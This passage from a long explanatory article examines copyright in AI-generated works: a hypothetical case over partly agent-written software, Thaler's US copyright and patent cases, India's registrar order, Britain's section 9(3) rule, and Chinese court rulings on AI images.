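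Tideline must first prove that it owns a valid copyright. The certificate helps, because courts presume that a copyright is valid if the owner registered it within five years of publication. Tideline must then prove that the rival copied something the copyright covers. The certificate helps much less with this because it doesn't identify the lines the engineers wrote, so Tideline would need its version history or testimony from the engineers. According to Bloomberg Law, it is unclear how best to prove that someone copied the human contributions to code written partly by agents.

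To be protected, the engineers' lines also have to be expression. Copyright does not cover what a program does, so the rival may use the same method for deciding which boats to move. If there are only a few sensible ways to write a routine, even the engineers' exact wording may have little protection.

| What the rival took | What Tideline can claim under copyright |
|---|---|
| Some of the agents' code and nothing else | Nothing |
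| The whole program | The engineers' code, as far as it is creative expression, and perhaps the program's overall arrangement |
| All the agents' code, in the same arrangement, with new code in place of the engineers' | Perhaps the arrangement, if the engineers chose it creatively |
| The program's functions, in entirely new code | Nothing |

Copyright protection for an arrangement of code is thin because it covers the structure but not the code itself. An engineer who puts standard components in a standard order may have no protection.

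Now suppose the rival copied the whole program and took in $2 million in revenue from it in a year. To claim the rival's profits, Tideline has to prove only that revenue. The rival must then prove its expenses, say $1.2 million, which leaves a profit of $800,000. It must also prove how much of that profit came from sources other than the engineers' code, such as the agents' code or its own sales staff. If the court attributes three-quarters of the profit to those other sources, Tideline gets $200,000.

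Tideline's share of the profit need not match the 20% of lines the engineers wrote. Their code might be the reason customers buy the program, or it might only run the login screen. The rival has to prove what the other factors contributed, so it may have to pay more if its evidence is poor.

Tideline could also claim damages for sales it lost to the rival, as long as the court did not count the same money twice. But the rival could argue that it would have won those customers lawfully, by taking the agents' code and writing its own replacement for the engineers' code. This argument would be stronger if that code were easy to replace.

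If Tideline chose statutory damages, the whole program would count as one work, so it could get at most $150,000, and that much only if the infringement was willful. That is less than its share of the profits in this example, but statutory damages would be useful if the rival had earned little or kept poor records. The minimum award also stays the same however little of the code humans wrote. If the rival had copied only a few hundred creative lines written by an engineer, Tideline could still claim at least $750 unless the infringement was innocent, though the judge might well award an amount near the minimum.

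If Tideline had waited until July to apply, it would have missed the three-month deadline, and the copying would already have begun. Tideline could still sue for its losses and the rival's profits, but not for statutory damages or attorney's fees.

The uncertainty over who wrote which lines also gives Tideline some protection in practice. A rival with the source code usually cannot tell which 80,000 lines are free to copy, and the disclaimer does not identify them. A cautious rival might have its own agents write a new program instead.

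### How companies have adapted

In July 2026, Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reported that, in response to the lack of copyright, businesses were documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets. Ivy Estoesta, a lawyer at Sterne Kessler, described clients who were writing rules for their staff's use of AI so that they could still claim protection for the results.

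The law firm Baker Donelson recommends keeping design documents that show people's creative decisions, along with a version history of what people and the AI did. Bloomberg Law suggests recording the AI's rejected suggestions too. These records would help Tideline prove which code its engineers wrote, but they cannot make someone an author. If an engineer rejected nine versions of a function and accepted the tenth, a log would prove that the engineer chose it, but in the Copyright Office's view, choosing one output is not enough to make the engineer its author.

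Bloomberg Law also suggests, rather optimistically, that specifications, the documents in which people tell agents what to build, may be "IP protection gold." As with a long prompt, copyright in a specification does not extend to what the agents make from it. The owner has a better argument if an engineer wrote detailed pseudocode (an outline of a program in informal language) and its structure and creative choices are still visible in the finished code. Such pseudocode would be closer to Kris Kashtanova's drawing for *Rose Enigma* than to an ordinary prompt.

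Trade secret law is often more useful than copyright for AI-written code because it does not require an author. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tideline could therefore bring a trade secret claim over all 100,000 lines that the contractor passed on, if it had taken such steps.

But this protection is easy to lose. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally posted about 500,000 lines of internal code for Claude on the developer platform GitHub, then sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Such notices depend on copyright. Avery Williams, a lawyer quoted by Jahner, said that companies could once fall back on copyright after a careless disclosure, but that it "goes away if AI wrote the software." The leak did not settle how much of Anthropic's code has copyright, which depends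 on what its engineers contributed.

Several lawyers also told Jahner that a company probably can't claim code as a trade secret after putting it into a public chatbot. And trade secret law lets a competitor develop the same thing independently. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) points out that AI makes this almost free, since a competitor can describe an existing product and have a model work out how to build it.

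Contracts can provide some of the protection that copyright doesn't. Tideline can make its customers and contractors promise not to copy any of its code, whoever wrote it, but that promise doesn't bind a stranger who finds the code online. *When Code Writes Itself*, by Tsang, Patel and Hayes, sees a growing role for patents, which can cover the methods a program uses.

Some companies also now say less about how much they use AI. The law professor Edward Lee, who had argued that Anthropic's publicity about its AI-written code weakened its copyright claims, told Jahner that such boasts had since diminished. In an interview quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Abbott recalled that many drug developers' websites had advertised AI-generated drugs until Thaler's patent cases, when "all that stuff fell off the internet."

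This partly supports Abbott's 2019 statement to the Copyright Office that refusing protection would tempt people to hide the machine's role. But his account is anecdotal, and a company that removes a boast from its website has not necessarily lied in an application.

### Does AI output need copyright as an incentive?

Abbott argued in the petition that the human-authorship requirement eliminates "any incentive whatsoever" to develop and use creative AI to make socially valuable works. The Department of Justice replied that this "vastly overstates" the case's significance. That was a good reason for the Supreme Court not to hear the case, but it did not address whether AI output needs copyright, and the government offered no evidence on that question.

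Abbott's claim is too strong as he put it. AI companies can sell access to their systems without anyone owning the output, and their customers can save time and money by using it. In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and other academics supporting Thaler warned that without copyright, free-riders would exploit other people's investments and discourage the use of AI. But they also cited a McKinsey survey in which 78% of respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one part of the business. AI use had become common even though the Copyright Office was refusing to protect purely AI-generated material.

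The survey cannot show how much more people would create, or spend on creating, if they could own the results. It also covers all business uses of AI, including many unrelated to making works for sale. The academics' other figures, such as forecasts of what AI could add to the economy, do not isolate the effect of copyright either.

Software owners may need copyright less than before. The law firm Vorys points out that vibe coding greatly reduces the up-front cost of writing a program. If agents can write in an afternoon what used to take a team several months, the owner has less investment to recover. Rodrigues made a related point to Jahner, asking why a competitor would steal a program it could quickly make itself.

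This reasoning is less convincing when the code is cheap to generate but the finished product is expensive to develop. Suppose Tideline's engineers wrote none of its program, but the company spent $1 million having agents build and test hundreds of versions before it found one that boatyards liked. A rival who copied that version would avoid nearly all of the cost. The case for protecting AI output is probably strongest for a work like this, which is expensive to develop but contains little human expression. But copyright is an awkward way to protect it, because copyright does not reward effort alone.

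Companies' behavior is also mixed evidence. They have continued to use vibe coding even though copyright may not protect the code, which is hard to reconcile with Abbott's claim that they have no incentive to use it. But Law360 reports that some keep people involved in their most valuable projects. If they do this only to get copyright, and AI agents would have done the job as well for less, the rule is costing them money. They may also have other reasons, such as wanting someone to check the code.

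Abbott also argued in the petition, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, that the rule frustrates copyright's goal of spreading works as well as encouraging their creation. A company that can protect its code only by keeping it secret has less reason to publish it. This is a fair point about software, although many companies kept their source code secret long before AI could write it. The argument is weaker for songs and pictures, which usually earn money only if people can hear or see them.

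Lee suggested to Jahner that Congress consider a separate, more limited right for AI-written software. Congress could use it to protect expensive projects for a short time without deciding that a machine is an author or giving every generated file a copyright that lasts for decades. Lawmakers would still need better evidence that these projects depend on legal protection.

### Claims against human creators

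Copyright in AI output could also discourage people from creating. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* describes a brief in Thaler's case from conservative groups, which worried that owners of AI-generated works would claim large damages from human creators. For example, a company could generate a million pictures, put them online and look for illustrators whose work resembled any of them.

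The company would have to prove copying, because an illustrator who independently draws a similar picture has not infringed. But an illustrator may have trouble showing that they never saw a picture that was freely available online, and may settle to avoid paying a lawyer. If the company had registered 100 of the pictures as separate works and accused someone of copying them all, it could demand between $75,000 and $3 million in statutory damages, even without alleging willfulness. Today the illustrator can answer that pictures made entirely by a machine have no copyright, a defense that Thaler's position would have removed.

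Registration would limit such claims somewhat. The company would have to pay fees and register early to get statutory damages. If it published the pictures as one collection, a court might treat them as a single compilation and make only one award.

The groups also argue that fair use depends on an author's implied consent, which an AI system cannot give. This argument is weaker, because the four factors that Congress listed for judging fair use do not include consent. A critic can quote from a book over its author's objections, so the lack of a human author should not prevent fair use.

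There is little evidence yet of a flood of claims, but this does not show that the worry is unfounded, because the present rule makes such claims hard to bring. Disputes over AI-generated material have begun to reach the courts. According to an article quoted by Copyhype (2026), two game companies sued a French talent agency in California in November 2025 over its alleged copyright in the "Italian Brainrots," a group of AI-generated meme characters that appear in the companies' game. The companies want the court to declare what rights, if any, the agency has.

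### The government's position on training

On 1 September 2026, the Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the lawsuits that The New York Times and other copyright owners had brought against OpenAI. It argued that training a language model on copyrighted text is fair use, because the purpose is to teach the model patterns in language and the training itself shows none of the text to the public. It wanted courts to consider separately any output that reproduces an article. The filing does not bind the judge, and because it concerns existing copyrights, it does not address who is the author of a new work. Whether or not OpenAI wins, Maria will still be the author of her story, and her AI-generated pictures will still have no author. The department also wrote that "Human beings create original works using LLMs" (large language models), which is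 consistent with its brief in *Thaler* because it does not specify how much of the work the human being has to do.

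## The same question in patent law and in other countries

In the first footnote of its brief, the Department of Justice noted that Thaler had petitioned the Supreme Court in March 2023 over whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law, and that the justices had declined to hear that case too. Neither refusal was a ruling on the merits. But the refusal in the patent case left in place an appeals court decision that had reached the same result as Millett's copyright opinion with a much shorter argument.

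### An inventor is an "individual"

Thaler had filed two patent applications that named his AI system DABUS, the "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience," as the only inventor. According to JD Supra, he maintained that he had not contributed to the conception of either invention. The patent office rejected the applications, and a trial court in Virginia upheld the decision. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles patent cases, also ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022).

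The judges could decide the case on the word "individual" alone. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual," which ordinarily means a human being, as WilmerHale's *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2022) explains. That definition also excludes companies. If an engineer invents a valve at work, the employer may own the patent, but the engineer is still the inventor.

The Copyright Act does not define "author," and it lets companies be authors, so Millett had to infer the word's meaning from other provisions. The patent ruling supports her conclusion only modestly. Thaler could even use it against the government by arguing that Congress knows how to write "individual" when it wants to exclude machines. That argument mostly fails because Congress added the definition of "inventor" in 2011, 35 years after it passed the Copyright Act, so the wording is weak evidence of what the earlier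 Congress meant by "author." The government did not rely on the Federal Circuit's reasoning, and its footnote cites only the petition and the denial.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has since withdrawn its February 2024 guidance on inventions that people make with AI and replaced it with *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, published on 28 November 2025. Examiners must still reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The test for human inventors is conception, which means that a person must have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." A general goal or a research plan is not enough.

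Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system produces one that works. She had a goal but no particular solution, so it is doubtful that she conceived the molecule. The USPTO compares AI to laboratory equipment and accepts that it may "generate ideas" for a human inventor. But the agency does not explain whether the chemist becomes the inventor by recognizing that the system's idea is good.

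On paper, the new test is arguably harder than the old one for someone who works alone with an AI system. The 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use to identify joint inventors, which requires each person to make a significant contribution. Someone working alone with AI can no longer rely on that test and must have conceived the invention. In practice, the change probably helps applicants, because the USPTO presumes that they have named the right inventors. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to the new administration rather than to a change in the law, and say that officials are encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

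The Copyright Office requires AI users to disclaim the AI-generated parts of a work. The USPTO's guidance doesn't divide an invention into human and machine parts, so the chemist either gets a patent on the molecule as its inventor or gets nothing. Thaler would get nothing under either approach, since he told both offices that the machine had done the creative work.

### India finds an author Thaler did not name

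Thaler applied to register "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" in India on 3 May 2022. He named DABUS as the author, although his American application had credited the Creativity Machine. Nearly four years later he still had no decision, and in *Thaler v. Union of India* (2026) he asked the Delhi High Court to order one. One of his lawyers was Ankit Sahni, whose picture "Suryast" is the subject of the lawsuit in California.

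India's Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat P. Pandit, rejected the application on 31 August 2026. But in the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), he accepted far more of Thaler's case than any American official or judge had.

Section 2(d) of India's Copyright Act of 1957 made this possible. It names the author for each kind of work, such as the composer for a piece of music and the producer for a film. Clause (vi), which Parliament added in 1994, covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that are "computer-generated" and names their author as "the person who causes the work to be created."

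Thaler's side argued that DABUS was the immediate cause of the picture and Thaler only an "upstream" cause. They said naming DABUS would make the register accurate, because Thaler would otherwise get credit for a picture he did not directly create and might not have had the skill to make. They conceded that DABUS could not own or transfer a copyright, but pointed out that a film's producer, and therefore its author, can be a company.

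Pandit replied that "person" means someone or something the law already recognizes as a person. A film company is a legal person before it makes any films, but DABUS is not one. The American courts had given much the same answer to Thaler's argument about works made for hire.

Pandit then asked who had caused this picture to exist. In India, Thaler had supplied details missing from the American file. He had trained the system on photographs he took himself and on thesaurus entries and English sentences he had chosen. He had also written short descriptions to link the words to the photographs. He gave the system no text prompt and did not intervene while it produced the picture. Pandit concluded that Thaler had caused the picture by building the system, supplying the material and starting the process. Owning the system would not have been enough, so Thaler's American argument from the cow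 and her calf would have failed in India as well.

The picture also had to be original, which in India requires a minimal degree of creativity. Pandit found enough creativity in its particular arrangement of colors and forms, since nothing showed that DABUS had copied an earlier work or that Thaler had determined the image in advance. This is the most debatable part of the order. Pandit wrote that the expression must originate from the author and show some skill and judgment, but Thaler said he had exercised none over the final image. Pandit resolved this by reading the originality requirement together with clause (vi), so that the person who causes a computer-generated work need not have chosen every element of it. That reading gives the clause a practical effect, but it also lets a person be the author of creative choices that nobody made.

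At a hearing in June 2026, the Office had offered to let Thaler name himself as the author. He would agree only if it also recorded DABUS as the system that generated the picture. Pandit refused to treat his conditional agreement as a correction, and rejected the application because it still named a machine. Thaler may apply again as the author. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reported the ruling accurately, but an Indian court could still disagree with Pandit about Thaler's authorship, since Pandit could reject an application that named DABUS without deciding who the author was.

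India's patent office refused to accept Thaler's DABUS as an inventor. According to IP Helpdesk's *India’s Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026), the official who decided the case ruled that an inventor must be able to hold and transfer rights.

### The British rule and the plan to repeal it

Britain has had a similar copyright rule since 1988. When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work that has no human author, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in these works lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which they were made, so the term doesn't depend on an author's lifespan.

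The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains where the rule came from. Lord Young, the minister responsible for the bill, described it as the first copyright law in the world to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and wanted people to be able to invest in AI with confidence. Ministers had in mind works such as weather maps and statistical data, which were expensive to produce and did not clearly have copyright. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have comparable rules, but most countries don't.

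The government thinks that the "author" of work made with a general-purpose AI system today will usually be the person who typed the prompt. That is a sensible reading, because the picture depends on the prompt. But the company that built the system also made arrangements necessary for the picture to exist, and British courts have hardly tested the rule.

They would also have to resolve a contradiction. Section 9(3) applies only to original works, and British courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, one that reflects the author's creative choices and "personal touch." A work with no human author seems unable to meet that definition. The government thinks a court would probably find some use for the rule, since Parliament plainly meant it to have an effect, but cannot describe an original work made entirely by a machine.

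In March 2026 the government proposed to abolish the rule unless evidence of its value emerges. In its public consultation, 78% of those who answered online did not want to keep the protection. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because fewer than half of all respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works and many people in the creative industries sent template replies. The government's better reason was the lack of evidence that anyone uses the protection. OpenAI told the consultation that repeal would not affect it, because it does not claim copyright in what its systems produce.

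The government also observed that the United States and China attract more investment in AI than Britain does, although neither has such a rule. This is weak evidence against Abbott's claim that AI needs copyright as an incentive, because both countries have far larger economies and many other advantages.

Repeal would mainly affect text and images. British law protects sound recordings and films even if no one was creative in making them. A recording of birdsong has copyright, for example, and an AI-generated recording would keep its copyright after repeal. Works that people make with AI's help would also still be protected if the creative expression came from a person.

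The law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* describes repeal as still the government's preferred option. Little seems to have happened since. On 13 October 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to a minister to ask who in the government was now responsible for AI and copyright. Her letter, in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), does not mention section 9(3). The government does not appear to have introduced a repeal bill by early December, so the rule remains law.

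### Peach blossoms, butterfly chairs and a cat pendant

China has no special rule for computer-generated works. Its courts ask whether the person using the AI system contributed enough original intellectual effort to qualify as an author under the ordinary rules, and the answer has depended on what that person did and could prove.

The first person to win such a case over an image was Li, in the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v Liu* (2023). Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a realistic picture of a young woman and posted it on the social media platform Xiaohongshu. A blogger named Liu cut off Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024), the court relied on Li's having selected and ordered over 150 prompts, set parameters, and adjusted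 both until the picture matched what he had in mind. The court ordered Liu to apologize and pay 500 yuan, about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan.

Li's 150 prompts are not really comparable to Jason Allen's 624. Li arranged his in order, so they were evidently words and phrases that he submitted together, while Allen's were successive attempts at a picture. Li won his case, though he may have made far fewer attempts than Allen.

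A court in Changshu also ruled for the user of an image generator, in a decision announced in March 2025. According to Global Law Experts, the user had refined the prompts, chosen among several outputs and edited the result.

Later that month, a court in nearby Zhangjiagang ruled against a woman who had used Midjourney to make three pictures of children's chairs. She had asked for chairs with a jelly texture in the shape of a cute pink butterfly, and posted the pictures with her prompts to attract a manufacturer. A group of companies discussed a license with her, but when the talks failed, they used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them and sold the chairs. She sued for 200,000 yuan. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that she had entered her prompts in a single pass and changed nothing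 afterward. The court also noted that she could not get Midjourney to produce the same chairs again.

Her failure to reproduce the chairs is weak evidence, for the same reason as the Copyright Office's second picture of the cat in a robe. A better reason for the result is that she made no later choices or changes.

Zhou, who made a picture of a cat pendant, sued a company that had used the picture in its promotions. Zhou had no record of the original prompts and tried to recreate the process with the same software during the lawsuit. The Beijing court found that this "after-the-fact simulation" did not show how Zhou had made the picture, and a higher court agreed, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. One of the judges advised people to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and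 changed. Allen refused to show the Copyright Office his prompts, so he might also have lost in Beijing.

The prompts themselves may have no protection in China. National Law Review's *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026) describes a case in which a Shanghai court refused copyright for six sets of prompts for pictures of jellyfish, mushrooms and other subjects in the style of the artist Alphonse Mucha. The US Copyright Office, by contrast, is more willing to protect a long prompt than the picture made from it.

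Technology's Legal Edge suggests that China and the United States may be converging, because both require human input. They do share that principle, but they disagree about which human input counts. On the facts as the Beijing court described them, the US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register Li's picture.

### Two pictures under four sets of rules

Suppose Nadia wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. She spends a week writing 300 prompts, adjusts the settings as she goes and keeps every version, but she does no editing by hand. Her picture and Thaler's would probably fare like this:

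| Country | Who has copyright in Thaler's picture? | Who has copyright in Nadia's picture? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody, on the facts Thaler gave | Nobody, in the Copyright Office's view; no court has decided |
| India | Thaler, in the Registrar's view, but he must name himself as author to register it | Probably Nadia |
| United Kingdom | Probably Thaler, under section 9(3) | Probably Nadia, under section 9(3) or as an ordinary author |
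| China | Probably nobody | Probably Nadia, because she can prove what she did |

Thaler's picture is more likely to qualify for copyright in Britain and India than in China because the British and Indian rules depend mainly on who brought a work about. Thaler brought this one about, even though he left the composition to the machine. Chinese courts look for the person's own creative choices, and Nadia has a record of a week of hers. Thaler might point to the photographs he took for training, but he would have to show that his choices shaped this particular picture, and he has insisted that they did not.

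If Britain repeals section 9(3), Thaler will probably have no claim there. Nadia will have to show that the picture expresses her own creative choices, and British judges could then face the same dispute over prompts as the judge in Allen's case.

### Naming a person by statute

The British and Indian rules show that a legislature can assign authorship of a machine's output to a person without treating the machine as an author. Congress has already done something similar for employers. It could pass a law under which whoever causes a computer to generate a work is considered its author, and set a fixed copyright term. The Department of Justice's reading of the current Copyright Act would not prevent this.

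The Constitution might prevent Congress from extending copyright to works made without a human author, since the D.C. Circuit left open whether it too requires one. A law modeled on the UK's section 9(3) would at least name a person as the author. But *Sarony* tied copyright in a photograph to the author's own conception, which Thaler says he never had, and Congress cannot supply it by naming him the author. The rule that treats employers as authors avoids this problem because a human still made the work.

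The British example helps Abbott show that protection for machine-made works is possible. But Parliament had to write a special rule to provide it, so the example does not show that the US Copyright Act already does. Thaler's own Artificial Inventor Project describes the British author as "deemed or legally fictionalized," and the American Act contains no such fiction for the owner or user of a machine. Britain's experience also does not make a strong case for adopting one, because after 38 years its government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection.
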